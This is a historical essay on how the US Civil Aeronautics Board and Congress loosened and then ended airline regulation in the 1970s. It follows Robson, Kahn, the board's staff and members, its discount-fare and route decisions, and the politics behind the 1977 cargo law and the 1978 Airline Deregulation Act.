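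This self-interested reason fits the theorists' picture of officials better than it first appears. Niskanen assumed that a bureau's head gains reputation as the budget grows. Robson took over when he did not expect any budget to grow, so he looked for another way to build a reputation, and the change available to him was to reduce his own agency's powers.

President Ford sent Congress a bill to make such a reduction in October 1975. The Department of Transportation's *Aviation Act of 1975* (1976), a brochure explaining it, shows how cautious the bill was. Under the bill, airlines could cut fares by up to 20 per cent in the first year and 40 per cent in the second without the board's interference. From the third year, the board could block a cut only if the fare fell below the direct cost of the flight. Airlines could also raise fares by up to 10 per cent a year.

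The bill would loosen control of routes more slowly. The board would have five years to remove the restrictions it had attached to existing certificates, such as bans on nonstop flights. After that, from 1981, each airline could add about 5 per cent a year to its route mileage, a pace at which it would take around fourteen years to double its network. New companies could apply for nonstop routes that no certificated airline was flying or, from 1978, buy routes from existing airlines. The board would still judge mergers and pay subsidies, and the bill set no date for closing it.

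The Senate's aviation subcommittee took evidence on five days between 6 and 13 April 1976 (Senate Commerce Committee, *Regulatory reform in air transportation*, 1976). Aviation Week's *Aviation Daily History*, in its entry for 9 April, reports that Robson wanted a substantial but gradual reduction in the board's control of entry, exit and pricing. He complained that Ford's bill proposed "too much change in too short a time".

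People reasonably remember April 1976 as the month when the board came out for deregulation. Robson, its head, was asking Congress to take away much of its authority, a year after the board had been defending the system. But he was then more cautious than President Ford, who had appointed him, and much more cautious than Pulsifer's group, who wanted entry controls gone before Ford's 5 per cent rule would have started.

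He gave fuller reasons in 1977, after leaving the board, in a panel discussion published as *Competition in the Airlines* (Kennedy, Casey and colleagues, 1977). He said that two airlines sharing a route had no reason to cut fares, since no other airline could join them "without going through agonies at the CAB". He added that the transistor had made electronics far cheaper, but the jet engine had barely reduced normal fares because the airlines had used most of the gain to add flights.

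Albert Casey of American Airlines warned that airlines would burn at least a billion extra gallons of fuel in the first year of free competition. Robson replied that Americans could open a drugstore on almost any street corner without asking the government, but did so only where they thought it made business sense. He saw no reason to assume that all airline managers were fools.

A libertarian in the audience then asked whether the time had come to abolish the board gradually. Robson answered that the need for regulation, if there had ever been one, was gone and that the law should change to match, but he did not say that the agency should go. Kennedy, equally careful, wanted a "substantially reduced presence" for the federal government and called the Senate bill the strongest proposal with a reasonable chance of passing.

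Casey also said that the bill's own drafters admitted it would require a larger staff and budget for the CAB. He opposed the bill and may have exaggerated. But if he was even partly right, an official could have supported reform in 1977 and expected the agency to grow, at least for a while. Robson's support for a new law is therefore poor evidence that he wanted the agency closed.

### Kahn's account of his own change of mind

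Kahn became known as the father of airline deregulation. In *A Grateful Response and Supplement*, Kahn (2008) disputed the common story that President Carter chose an economist who already believed the board should be abolished and sent him to Washington to close it. He objected in particular to a journalist who had portrayed him as a deregulator from the start.

Alfred Kahn at first turned down the job of chairing the board, in the spring of 1977. Susan Dudley gives four reasons in a tribute published in the magazine Regulation (2011) after his death, drawing on her interview with him in July 2010 for an oral history project at George Washington University. He was not sure that airlines could survive unregulated competition. Oil had become expensive, and he did not much want to help people "jet all over the world". He also had some sympathy for the idea that busy routes should support quiet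 ones. And he would have preferred to run the Federal Communications Commission, since he had dealt with telephone companies for years. He proposed swapping jobs with Charles Ferris, Carter's choice for that post, arguing that Ferris could not possibly know less about airlines than he did.

Kennedy then telephoned Kahn and told him to take the CAB job, and Kahn got a message that the president wanted to see him. He concluded that regulatory reform would start with airlines, and he accepted. Carter announced the nomination on 19 May, according to the White House's *Civil Aeronautics Board Nomination of Allred E. Kahn To Be a Member* (1977), whose title misspells his first name.

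When Kahn arrived at the board, he had a firm view of what was wrong but not of what to do about it. He had explained in his textbook how regulation tends to spread. When airlines that cannot compete on price add flights and better meals instead, the regulator can restrict those as well. In a speech at Georgetown University on 4 May 1978, he extended this reasoning to an official who specifies the size of the sandwiches to close yet another gap in the rules. Kennedy had heard part of this argument when Kahn testified at the 1975 hearings, but Kahn had not called for deregulation then.

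He worried most that deregulation would lead to what economists call destructive competition. An airline with expensive planes and empty seats will accept almost any fare that covers the fuel and the meal, and if every airline does so, many may fail. He also doubted that airlines facing competition would serve small communities at a loss, as they could when the board protected their profitable routes. Looser regulation of fares and routes might have avoided both dangers, and in his first months he tried to achieve it.

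The daily work of regulating airlines persuaded Kahn that it would not succeed. In 1978 he gave a congressional committee a list of questions that he and his colleagues had been asked to settle. They included whether an air taxi could buy a fifty-seat plane and whether a scheduled airline could carry stranded charter passengers at charter rates. The board was also asked whether an airline could offer skiers a fare that it would refund if there was no snow, and whether two affiliated companies could dress their employees in similar uniforms. Kahn told the committee that he asked himself every day whether this was what his mother had raised him to do.

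The list helps to explain why partial reform was so hard. Several of the questions existed only because the board regulated some airlines less strictly than others. Small aircraft were exempt from its economic rules, so it had to decide what to do when an air taxi operator wanted a bigger plane. Charter companies could charge less than scheduled airlines, so it had to keep charter and scheduled passengers apart. Each time the board relaxed a rule for one group, it created a new boundary to enforce. Kahn told Dudley that "it gets worse if you go slow" and that nobody could manage the process.

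Kahn met another difficulty when he considered opening Chicago's Midway Airport to new competition. The small airlines that hoped to fly there asked for two years without rivals to establish themselves. Although Kahn believed in competition, he was sympathetic and considered agreeing, which would have created another protected market. His staff opposed the idea, and he refused.

Kahn also treated his inability to predict the result as a reason to deregulate. When a group of security analysts in New York asked him what a deregulated industry would look like, he answered that if he knew the most efficient arrangement, he would continue to regulate. The economists' failure to predict hubs is consistent with this argument, which assumes that such surprises will happen. One might still object that a person who cannot predict the result should prefer steps that are easy to reverse and keep the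 board in reserve. The best reply from Kahn's own experience is the Midway request. As long as a board could grant protection, people would ask for it, and some would have an appealing case.

By Kahn's account, about six months of gradual reform convinced him that there was "no acceptable half-way house". He took up the post in June 1977, so he reached this view around the end of 1977. In *Reflections of an Unwitting 'Political Entrepreneur'*, Kahn (2008) wrote that eighteen months separated the thorough regulation he had inherited from genuine deregulation.

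Kahn gave these recollections thirty years later, and he enjoyed telling stories. One of his favourites was about a cargo of sheep that had to fly from Virginia to England while the ewes were in heat. In his 2008 version, the owner rang him in the early evening to ask what had happened to the paperwork, but in Dudley's version an airline rang in the middle of the night. Kahn told the story at least as early as February 1979, in a talk. He also had a motive for remembering himself as open-minded, because a regulator should not decide a case before hearing it.

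The main point still seems right, because he stopped short of endorsing deregulation in his 1975 testimony, and he and his colleagues at first called their work "regulatory reform".

Kahn's phrase about the half-way house concerned the board's powers. He also wanted the agency itself abolished by the summer of 1978, when Howard Cannon, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, remarked that Kahn had said publicly several times that he wanted to put himself out of a job. Levine, who worked under Kahn, writes that the board first resisted its own closure and then promoted it, and cites Kahn's testimony to a House subcommittee that year.

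### The people around Kahn

As chairman, Kahn had one of the board's five votes, so he could not deregulate anything alone. He and Mary Schuman, an aide in the Carter White House, urged the president to appoint Elizabeth Bailey to the board. Bailey had joined Bell Laboratories as a programmer in 1960 and in 1972 became the first woman to earn a doctorate in economics at Princeton (Connell 2023, *Elizabeth Bailey*). She later said she never had as much fun professionally as when deregulating the airlines.

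Two economists were still not a majority on the board. Kahn also thanks Joseph Minetti and Lee West, who were already members when he arrived. Carter had not chosen either of them for their views on deregulation, so the White House's appointments cannot fully explain how the board voted.

Kahn had more freedom in choosing his staff. Roach, who had years of experience at the board and was convinced that it needed drastic reform, returned in 1977 and became his closest adviser. Darius Gaskins became chief economist, and later worked to deregulate trucking as chairman of the Interstate Commerce Commission. The general counsel, Phil Bakes, was in Kahn's words "a gift to us from Senator Kennedy".

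Levine had argued for more than a decade that airline regulation was unnecessary. When Kahn invited him to help run it, Levine hesitated because he had other attractive offers. Kahn told him that the reforms would go ahead with or without him, and asked how he would feel if he had taken no part. Levine promptly accepted.

These appointments cast some doubt on Kahn's picture of himself as undecided, since he is unlikely to have hired Levine to make small adjustments. But Kahn told Dudley that Roach and Gaskins had helped to change his mind, and in the Midway decision his staff were clearly firmer than he was. He seems to have favoured deregulation well before he knew how far to take it, and he chose staff who wanted to take it all the way.

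The White House's part is harder to measure than Kennedy's. Kennedy pressed Kahn to take the chairmanship and supplied the board's top lawyer. Kahn did not see Schuman's influence at the time, but others later told him it had been powerful. The White House and Kennedy were both looking for people who would support reform. Neither seems to have required a promise to close the agency, and Kahn would not have given one in the spring of 1977.

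### What senators asked the new members in 1978

By 1978, senators were asking nominees to the board directly about their experience of the industry. *Nomination—Civil Aeronautics Board* (1978) records the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on 21 August for Gloria Schaffer, Connecticut's secretary of state. During her unsuccessful campaign for the Senate in 1976, she had complained that presidents filled regulatory posts with unqualified people, including candidates whom voters had rejected. When Senator Cannon read her words back to her and asked how she would have voted on a nominee with no experience of the industry, she said she hoped to learn fast.

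Cannon then told Schaffer about Kahn's goal of putting himself out of a job and asked what hers was. She pointed out that Kahn had tenure at his university, which might influence his view. She supported the Senate's reform bill and gradual deregulation, but thought it would be irresponsible for the board simply to withdraw its oversight from such a vital industry. She said the CAB might one day cease to exist, but she could not say when. She intended to serve her full term, which ran to 1984.

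Marvin Cohen appeared before the same committee on 26 September, in a hearing printed under the same title, *Nomination—Civil Aeronautics Board* (1978). He was a lawyer from Tucson who had spent much of the 1970s representing mining companies and other large industrial customers before Arizona's utility regulators, usually to oppose increases in electricity rates. He said this work had taught him that the marketplace was probably a better regulator than "any board of three or five or more members".

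Cannon pressed him on this. Electricity companies have no competitors, so a regulator has to set their prices, and experience with them might not apply to airlines. Cohen conceded that his background was in utilities and that he knew very little about airlines beyond what he had read in the previous six months. But he had read both volumes of Kahn's treatise for his electricity cases, including the parts on airlines, and he thought the process of regulation was similar everywhere. He believed in markets before he knew much about the airline industry, and Kahn's book had helped to form that belief before the two men worked together.

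He also sided mostly with Kahn on procedure. As a trial lawyer he valued cross-examination on disputed facts that mattered to the decision, but he was content to drop the rest. Aviation lawyers earned their living from long hearings, so this was another sign that he did not share the interests of the people who usually appeared before the board.

When Cannon asked about Kahn's goal, Cohen said it would be a great distinction to help a regulatory body "self-destruct", if that served the public interest. Senator Wendell Ford asked whether he would vote himself out of a job, or recommend that Congress abolish the board, if deregulation worked. Cohen said he certainly would, and that he was not looking for job security.

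It was an easy answer to give, because both the Senate and the House had by then passed reform bills, and the man asking most of the questions had sponsored one of them. Cohen had no published writings or speeches on the subject that anyone could check his sincerity against. Levine points out that neither Robson nor Cohen was a tenured academic, which is a good reply to Schaffer's remark about Kahn. But losing a seat on the board would not have ruined either man. Robson went on to a senior post at the drug company G. D. Searle, and Cohen could return to the law, having spent fifteen years with his firm.

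Cohen's beliefs were also only part of the reason for his nomination. Western governors had asked Carter for a westerner, and Cohen had run Carter's 1976 campaign in his county. Schaffer, whose answer was much more guarded, joined the board too. So the president and the Senate wanted members who favoured reform, but they accepted both Cohen, who would recommend abolition, and Schaffer, who would not commit herself.

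Theories of regulation allow for this kind of selection, but they predict that it will favour people who suit the industry. In 1978 the people making the selection wanted less regulation, which most of the industry had opposed. Selection does not explain Pulsifer, who was already on the staff, or Robson, who became chairman without firm views. It explains Cohen best. Kahn left in October to advise the president on inflation. In *Civil Aeronautics Board Letter on the Resignation of Alfred E. Kahn*, Carter (1978) assured the members and staff of his support through the transition to a law that he said both he and the board had strongly supported. Cohen took over as chairman, having already told the Senate that he was willing to be one of the last.

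## How did the board loosen its own rules before Congress acted?

Congress did not change the law on passenger flights until 24 October 1978, so Robson and Kahn had to work under the same law that earlier boards had used to keep new airlines out.

The law set strict procedures but was vague about what the board should decide. The board could grant a route whenever it found that the "public convenience and necessity" required the service, and Congress had never defined those words. Earlier boards had mostly asked whether a route needed more flights, which it rarely did, because the airline already serving it was usually flying half-empty planes. A board that asked whether the route needed cheaper flights could approve new service under the same test.

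The board had even more freedom over fares. As Levine (1976) explained in *Financial Implications of Regulatory Change in the Airline Industry*, an airline changed a fare by filing the new one, and the board could suspend it for investigation. The board could therefore permit a fare cut simply by not suspending it.

The board could also exempt airlines from parts of the law, as it had done for operators of very small aircraft. But Congress had meant exemptions for operations that were limited in extent or affected by unusual circumstances, so they were a poor way to open a whole industry to competition. In the spring of 1975 Robson proposed an experiment, never carried out, that would have let airlines, including new ones, start or stop flying selected routes without the board's prior approval.

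The industry had defended the board's discretion. In January 1976, eight local service airlines objected that President Ford's bill would leave the board with too little. They were used to a board that protected airlines, but the law did not require it to do so.

### Discount fares

In the early 1970s the board was eliminating discounts, and by 1974 it had phased out promotional fares, including those for young people. Continental asked to sell economy seats at 15 per cent below the coach fare, arguing partly that cheap seats would attract new passengers. The board rejected that reasoning and insisted on tying fares more closely to costs.

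Under Robson, the board began to approve discounts again. The best known was American's Super Saver, introduced in the spring of 1977. It cut fares between New York and California by up to 45 per cent for people who booked well ahead and stayed at least a week. Kahn later said his board had "continued and generalized" Robson's policy.

The board generalised the policy by asking the airlines to "show cause", or explain why it should not go ahead with a change. According to Bailey, it asked why up to 35 per cent of all fares should not be sold at prices low enough to fill empty seats at quiet times. An airline no longer had to justify each discount, and a rival that objected had to argue against the whole policy.

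By October 1978, airlines could set fares within a certain range without asking the board, according to *The Deregulation of the U.S. Airline Passenger Industry* (Ellison, 1980). An airline could charge up to 50 per cent less than a standard fare. It could charge up to 10 per cent more on routes where at least four airlines had permission to fly, but only 5 per cent more where it carried 70 per cent or more of the traffic.

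Airlines could gain from discounts because their planes had so many empty seats. The 120-seat plane described earlier breaks even with 60 passengers paying $50 each. If the airline offers some seats at $30, each new passenger adds almost $30 of profit, since the plane was flying anyway. Each existing passenger who switches to the cheaper ticket costs the airline $20. It gains overall if it attracts more than two new passengers for every three who switch. Requiring passengers to book early and stay a week discouraged business travellers from switching, which made discounts much more likely to be profitable.

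The average load factor rose from about 56 per cent in 1977 to about 61 per cent in 1978, and passenger numbers from about 240 million to 275 million. Discounts were not the only cause, because the economy was also growing quickly. Ordinary fares changed less than the advertisements suggested. Ellison examined 71 busy short routes in the autumn of 1979 and found coach fares below the board's formula on only 18 of them. By then the price of jet fuel had risen by about half in a year, which would have pushed fares up under any system.

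### A new question about routes

Levine had warned in 1976 that freedom to cut fares might achieve little if the airlines on a route faced no threat of new competitors. Airlines filed their fares publicly, so each could see a rival's cut coming and signal a response. The board would probably have to let other airlines onto these routes for fares to fall much.

The board had seldom treated low fares as a reason to award an airline a route. Graham and Kaplan (1982), two economists on its staff, wrote that it often awarded routes without trying to find out which airline could fly them most cheaply. In 1977 the board began a series of cases on that question, called low-fare route proceedings.

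One of them concerned PSA, the intrastate airline whose fares Levine and Jordan had studied. PSA wanted to fly from California to Nevada, which would bring it under the board's control for the first time. On 28 October 1977 the board opened a case covering 22 routes from eleven California cities to Reno and Las Vegas. Eleven other airlines applied to join.

Two of the airlines already flying to Nevada tried to slow or narrow the case. Air California, one of the applicants, asked the board to add Orange County and Palm Springs, and Hughes Airwest objected that nobody had shown a need for more service there. The board replied in its *Order Regarding California-Nevada Low-Fare Route Proceeding* (1978), adopted on 5 January, that it had opened the case to explore "the need for low-fare services" and whether an airline could provide them economically, not on the premise that more service was needed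 in Hughes Airwest's sense.

Only 1,520 people had flown between Reno and Palm Springs in a year. Under its old approach, the board would have seen that as a good reason to keep a second airline out. It added the route anyway, partly to learn how many more people would fly at a lower fare.

United asked for a delay because it had just filed low fares itself. The board refused, because United's offer covered only three routes, all to Reno, and the members wanted to test a newcomer whose costs were already low. United's filing is a small piece of evidence for the board's approach, since United offered to cut fares to Nevada before PSA had permission to fly there.

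### Show-cause orders and Midway

The board's procedures were still slow. Robson, writing in the magazine Regulation (1998), compared its route hearings to a "kabuki dance" with elaborate choreography and a predictable ending. Continental waited eight years for permission to fly between San Diego and Denver. Anyone who opposed a new service could benefit by prolonging the case, because the route stayed closed until the board decided.

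A show-cause order removed much of that advantage. In an ordinary case, the applicant had to prove at a hearing that the public needed the service. With a show-cause order, the board announced what it intended to do and why, then gave opponents a deadline for objections. If nobody raised a serious dispute about the facts, the board could make the decision final based on the written arguments. An airline that wanted to keep a competitor out now had to object by the deadline and produce evidence.

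Kahn's board used the method to open airports that airlines were neglecting. Bailey's examples are Newark, Baltimore, San Jose and Chicago's Midway, each near a busier airport. The board asked airlines to show cause why it should not let any airline fly any route to or from such an airport.

Midway became the leading case. Southwest, which then served only four cities, all in Texas, had set up a subsidiary to fly from Midway to six Midwestern and eastern cities, including St. Louis, Detroit and Pittsburgh. According to Southwest Airlines, it promised fares up to 53 per cent below existing fares. The hearings opened on 31 January 1978, thirteen months after Southwest applied. Dennis Rapp, the board's managing director, persuaded the chief administrative law judge to cut the time for the case from fifteen weeks to eight. Kahn called this a major achievement, which suggests how slow the board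 usually was, but it saved only seven weeks after Southwest had already waited thirteen months.

The board had also been trying to speed up other cases. In November 1977 it set deadlines for finishing the cases it considered most important, and it later cited this policy when it refused United's request for a delay.

In the summer of 1978 the board opened Midway Airport to competition. The decision mattered at first mainly as a precedent. It had little immediate effect on travellers because Midway Airlines, a new company founded to use the airport, did not begin flying until late 1979, a year after Congress passed the new law.

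### Letting everyone in

The California–Nevada case shows why choosing winners took so much work. With twelve applicants and room for only one or two, the board had to compare their costs, schedules and finances, and the losers had reason to dispute the comparison. If the board could admit all of them, it only had to decide whether each was fit to fly.

The board called this multiple permissive authority because it allowed several airlines to fly the same route without requiring any of them to do so. An airline with an ordinary certificate had to get the board's consent before it stopped flying a route. With permissive authority, an airline could try a route and leave if it lost money, which made trying one much less risky.

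This also changed the value of a certificate, which had usually protected an airline from competitors on its route. Under multiple permissive authority, a certificate gave an airline only permission to fly the route, and the airline could expect others to hold the same permission.

Many airlines collected these permissions and left them unused. Ellison found that by the middle of 1979 American had begun flying 61 per cent of the new routes it had acquired under the Act, but local service airlines had begun only 6 per cent of theirs. Some of them said that too many other airlines had permission for the same routes. An unused permission could still be useful, because the board wanted airlines to be able to enter a route whenever fares rose high enough to attract them, rather than to put a second plane on every route.

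Bailey also lists the opening of the board's weekly meetings to the public among the reforms of Kahn's time. The board had little choice, since the Government in the Sunshine Act had required such commissions to hold most of their meetings in public since March 1977, three months before Kahn arrived. But meeting in public made it harder for the board to keep awarding routes the old way, which was to agree that it was some airline's turn and then ask a staff lawyer to think of the reasons.

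### Why price cuts came first

The board allowed deep price cuts before it allowed much freedom to raise prices. Bailey explains that it chose this order because travellers would gain at once. Airlines would gain too, at least in the short run, because they had empty seats to sell. Opening neglected airports would please cities that wanted flights and airlines that wanted routes. She and her colleagues hoped early successes would make members of Congress more comfortable voting for a deregulation bill.

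Deregulation had already succeeded in air cargo. In June 1976 Robson's board proposed that Congress deregulate cargo separately and almost completely. Existing cargo airlines could fly new routes immediately, and new companies could enter a year later. Congress passed a cargo law in November 1977, and Federal Express's shipments grew by 38 per cent in 1978, compared with 15 per cent the year before. Bailey writes that the predicted chaos did not occur.

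The sequence was less tidy than it looks in her account. Southwest applied to fly from Midway while Robson was still chairman, so Kahn's board inherited the application that became its leading case. Allowing discounts was also the easiest change to make, because the board only had to stop blocking them. A board with no political strategy might well have started with discounts too.

But the order did matter, as the reaction to later price increases suggests. In 1980 the board gave airlines much more freedom to raise fares, which let Eastern charge up to $88 for its shuttle between Washington and New York, which then cost $60. Consumer advocates attacked the decision and questioned whether it was legal. If travellers' first experience of deregulation in 1977 had been a price increase of almost half, Congress would have been much harder to persuade.

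### Could the board repeal its own law?

Opponents could reasonably argue that the law assumed some limit on competition, since it allowed competition "to the extent necessary" and new routes only where the public "required" them. If every fit airline was always necessary on every route, the test excluded nobody, and the board had in effect repealed part of a law that only Congress could repeal. *The Rise and Fall of the Civil Aeronautics Board* (Dempsey, 1979) has the subtitle "Opening Wide the Floodgates of Entry".

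The courts, however, had been willing to question the old restrictions, and the board could be sued for refusing competition as easily as for allowing it. Continental sued the board over a San Diego route after eight years of obstruction (Library of Congress, 2022). The board had rejected an administrative law judge's recommendation to allow a competing nonstop service, and the Justice Department urged the court to overturn the board's decision, according to Judge Leventhal's opinion in *Continental Air Lines v. CAB* (1975). Continental eventually got the route.

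Leventhal had also written, in a 1970 broadcasting case, that an agency may change its policy if it gives a reasoned explanation and does not simply ignore what it did before. Kahn's board had plenty of reasons to give. Its position on discounts was strong because the law let the board decide whether to suspend a fare and listed reasonable charges among the law's aims. The board could also defend admitting PSA to a particular route after hearing evidence about costs and fares.

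Blanket permission was harder to defend. Only a very loose reading of "required" could support the claim that the public required any airline that might wish to fly anywhere from Midway. The board could answer that the public needed the possibility of competition, even if it did not need each airline. That is sensible economics, but Congress probably did not mean anything like it in 1938.

Congress settled the question of routes in October 1978 with the Airline Deregulation Act. *Public Law 95-504* (1978), as the act is formally known, made reliance on "actual and potential competition" one of the board's aims, along with encouraging new airlines. A new service now had to be "consistent with" the public convenience and necessity instead of required by it, and opponents had to prove that it was inconsistent. Applicants no longer had to demonstrate a public need, according to Kansas State University's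 *Major Provisions of the Airline Deregulation Act*.

Congress also limited the board's discretion over fares. According to *Standard Industry Fare Level*, a Transportation Department guide, the board had to set a standard fare and adjust it for changes in airlines' costs, and the law set a range of reasonable prices around it. Before the Act, a new chairman with a majority could have undone most of Kahn's work by issuing different orders, but afterwards the board would have had to ask Congress to restore the old system.

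## How did a majority for ending the board form in Congress?

The Senate passed its airline bill in April 1978 by 83 votes to 9, and the House passed its own in September by 363 to 8. But the bill had "few friends" when the president first supported it in early 1977 (Carter 1978, *Airline Deregulation Legislation Statement on House of Representatives Action Approving the Legislation*). Most of the big airlines opposed it, along with their unions and most of their lenders. Congress first formed a majority for loosening the rules. The leading bills of 1975 to 1977 would have kept the board, and the plan to close it came late.

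### Ford asks for reform

A more radical idea had already failed in the 1960s, when Alan Boyd, a former chairman of the CAB, led the team that drafted President Johnson's bill to create a Department of Transportation. Boyd's draft would have phased out the independent agencies' authority, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *The Regulatory Era*. Johnson was sympathetic, but he thought that if he asked for a new department and deregulation at the same time, he would get neither.

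President Ford's Aviation Act of 1975 was milder. The White House's *Airline Regulatory Reform Legislation* (1975) contains a draft of the bill and the memos on which Ford based his decision. Paul O'Neill, a senior budget official, told Ford that the board itself would carry out the reform over five years. The slow pace was meant to answer critics who predicted chaos, and O'Neill expected nothing to take effect before 1977. The draft also included rules for how the board should amend airlines' certificates after January 1981, so its drafters plainly expected the board to exist then.

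Ford told Congress the same thing. In *Special Message to the Congress Proposing Reform of Airline Industry Regulation*, Ford (1975) wrote that the measures would create a "new regulatory scheme" that protected consumers instead of the industry. He argued that the board's protection had suited an infant industry and that the airlines had since matured. That argument could have led to abolishing the board, but Ford did not call for that.

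O'Neill also saw that airlines were a good place to start because air fares were a "pocketbook issue". The administration had bills for railways and trucking too, but few voters buy rail freight. O'Neill's office planned special briefings for reporters and consumer groups. Congress did not pass Ford's bill, and a week before leaving office he asked for reform again in his *Special Message to the Congress Proposing Airline Industry Regulatory Reform Legislation* (Ford, 1977).

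### Kennedy's three questions

By then Senator Edward Kennedy had made the subject much better known. In 1974 he was about to take over a minor subcommittee on administrative procedure, and he hired Stephen Breyer, a Harvard law professor, to run its staff. According to the Hoover Institution history, Breyer offered him a choice between airline competition and the procedural reforms proposed after Watergate, and Kennedy chose airlines.

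The subcommittee could only investigate and publicise, because authority to write airline law belonged to the Commerce Committee. This suited the Ford administration, which was still working on its bill. John Barnum, then acting Secretary of Transportation, recalled in a talk published by FindLaw that Kennedy's invitation let officials try out their ideas in "a friendly forum" before facing the Commerce Committee's aviation specialists.

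Breyer organised the 1975 hearings around three questions, which Bailey lists: whether the board's fares were too high, whether it had blocked new airlines, and whether reform would hurt small communities. These were narrower than the question of whether the public interest required economic regulation, which lawyers could have argued about for years.

The first two were about the past, so evidence could settle them. The comparison with PSA's fares settled the first, and the board's record of refusals settled the second.

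No hearing could settle whether small communities would lose flights without regulation, because that was a prediction. Reformers could show only that the board was not protecting small towns very well. In *Statement of Brock Adams* (1978), Carter's Secretary of Transportation testified that about 180 communities had lost service from certificated airlines in the previous fifteen years. A certificate did not guarantee flights even on large routes. Thomas Ascik's *Airline Deregulation* (1978), a briefing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, cites the board's own finding that no airline was serving 124 of the 500 largest nonstop markets for which airlines held certificates. These figures weakened the claim that regulation kept small towns connected, but towns that still had flights could reasonably worry about losing them.

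The hearings grew out of a dispute that ordinary travellers could follow, over board guidelines that would have ended cheap charter flights across the Atlantic. They also coincided with a scandal. *The Curious Origins of Airline Deregulation* (2020) cites newspaper reports from March 1975 about the suicide of the board's head of enforcement, who left a note accusing the board's chief of cutting off inquiries into airlines' political gifts. That June, The New York Times reported that a draft Senate study found the board had broken its own rules to help airlines. Breyer almost certainly leaked the study. So the public learned about the economic case and the alleged misconduct together, and it is hard to say how much each contributed to the majority in Congress.

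The subcommittee's report, published in early 1976, recommended that Congress limit the board's power to "control prices, restrict entry, and confer antitrust immunity", according to Navasarkian's *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector*. The report did not call for abolition either.

### Cannon changes his mind

Kennedy still needed the support of Howard Cannon of Nevada, who chaired the aviation subcommittee that could write the law. Cannon was neutral at first. The Hoover Institution history suggests that he held his own hearings in April 1976 because he did not want Kennedy to upstage him, which is plausible but only a guess.

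Cannon's bills show that his position changed gradually. In June 1976 he introduced a limited reform that the CAB had drafted, but only "by request", a label senators use when they introduce someone else's bill without endorsing it. In September he introduced a bill of his own. By the spring of 1977 he and Kennedy had combined their proposals, and that autumn Cannon's colleagues on the Commerce Committee rewrote the combined bill in eighteen drafting sessions over three months. They approved it 11 to 2 on 27 October.

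Rivalry with Kennedy might explain why Cannon took up the subject, but not how well he came to know the economic arguments. At Gloria Schaffer's nomination hearing in August 1978, he argued for permissive route authority himself. According to the Senate Commerce Committee record, he also said that his committee had found low barriers to entry and no substantial economies of scale, the same conclusion Richard Caves had published sixteen years earlier. He expected fares to rise in some places and worried that consumer groups would then lose interest. His new opinions did him no political harm in Nevada, because the state's casinos depended on visitors who could fly there cheaply.

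### Who wanted reform

The supporters had very different reasons. The co-sponsors of Kennedy's own bill, introduced in May 1976, included James Buckley, elected in New York on the Conservative Party's ticket. In the House, the conservative Republican Philip Crane introduced a bill much like Kennedy and Cannon's. Conservatives objected to a government agency stopping private companies from competing.

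Many liberals saw the board as a government agency that helped big business. *The Curious Origins of Airline Deregulation* traces this view to the left of the 1960s, including the historian Gabriel Kolko, who wrote about business and the origins of federal regulation. A study group led by Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, included a chapter on the CAB in its 1973 book *The Monopoly Makers*. Nader wanted to abolish the board, though he put more energy into getting new consumer protection laws. People on the left had reached much the same conclusion about whom regulators served as Stigler, whose theory of regulation is usually associated with the right. Kahn's textbook cited Kolko and Nader.

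Liberals could support this bill without opposing regulation in general. The board no longer handled safety, so they could vote to end its control of fares and still want strict inspections. Cannon drew a similar distinction, telling Schaffer that health care might need more regulation but air travellers were almost always better off with less.

Carter argued for deregulation mainly as a way to fight inflation, and in *Airline Deregulation Legislation Statement by the President* (1978) he called the Senate's vote an important step in that fight. The economic argument was weak. Passengers on the trunk and other regulated domestic airlines paid about $8.5 billion in 1974, roughly half of one per cent of the economy, so cutting every fare by a quarter would have produced a one-time drop in the general price level of little more than a tenth of one per cent. It was still good politics, because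 Carter had few popular remedies for inflation and could point to falling air fares, which voters noticed.

### Why the opposition split

In 1975 most airlines were appalled by the proposal to deregulate. Reason (1975), a libertarian magazine that favoured the reforms, quoted the airline executive Robert Oppenlander, who predicted that free entry and exit would lead to "the destruction of the nation's air transportation system". Airports borrowed against long leases with certificated airlines, and they feared that lenders might not trust a lease with an airline that could fail or leave. Unions stood to lose jobs and pay if lower-cost airlines entered. Small towns expected to lose flights.

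Most banks and other institutions that financed airlines also opposed reform. Airlines had earned an average return on investment of only 3.6 per cent over five years, and lenders argued that an industry this weak could not survive the uncertainty reform would bring. Reformers used the same figure to argue that the board was failing the airlines too, since they were earning far less than the 12 per cent it allowed.

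The industry became divided over deregulation. United, the largest airline, endorsed it in 1975. United had received almost no new routes in eight years, because the board preferred to give valuable routes to weaker companies. The board's favours to small airlines therefore came partly at United's expense, and United could expect to do better by choosing its own routes. Stigler's theory, by contrast, treats an industry as a group with a common interest in keeping competitors out.

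The unions were less effective than they might have been. The Air Line Pilots Association had no full-time lobbyists, and the economist Gary McDonnell has speculated that the unions expected the airlines to lobby for them. If so, they were relying on airlines that were increasingly divided.

The board's orders then weakened the airlines' case for resisting reform. A certificate gave an airline less protection now that Kahn's board was admitting several airlines to the same route. If rivals were coming anyway, an airline was better off with a law that also let it enter their routes and set its own fares. American's president, Albert Casey, was still arguing against reform in 1977, but the airline later changed sides. Its Super Saver discounts made it awkward to argue that low fares would ruin the industry.

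Adams told the House aviation subcommittee in March 1978 that opponents had once said the low fares in Texas and California could not spread to the rest of the country, but that some of them were now offering discounts of 30 to 50 per cent. He thought airlines had begun to cut fares seriously only when a law seemed imminent, and that the board had accepted some of the cuts only because it had a new chairman and members. The prospect of a law had therefore helped bring about the discounts that supported the case for it.

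But the discounts also gave Congress a reason to do nothing, since fares were falling without a law. Adams answered that a different board could reverse everything, and that even Kahn's board needed years to complete its "expedited" cases. A draft House bill would have let the board design the new system of entry and change it later. Adams objected that airlines and their lenders could not plan around rules the board could change. The companies had always asked for stability, and a law with fixed dates was beginning to look more likely to provide it than the board's discretion.

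### Cargo goes first

Congress first tried deregulation on air cargo. Robson's board had proposed deregulating cargo separately in June 1976, and the House Subcommittee on Aviation's *To Broaden the Power of the Civil Aeronautics Board to Grant Relief* (1976) records a hearing that August on a more modest plan to make it easier for the board to authorise all-cargo flights. In 1977 cargo was part of the larger bill, which had stalled in a dispute over passenger service.

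The airlines that specialized in cargo wanted to be free of the board, and lawyers for Federal Express and Flying Tiger worked closely with congressional committees. The passenger airlines also carried freight in the holds of their planes, but they took no position on cargo because they were concentrating on the passenger bill. Cannon then proposed an amendment that dealt only with cargo. It won approval on 20 October 1977, and Carter signed the law on 9 November.

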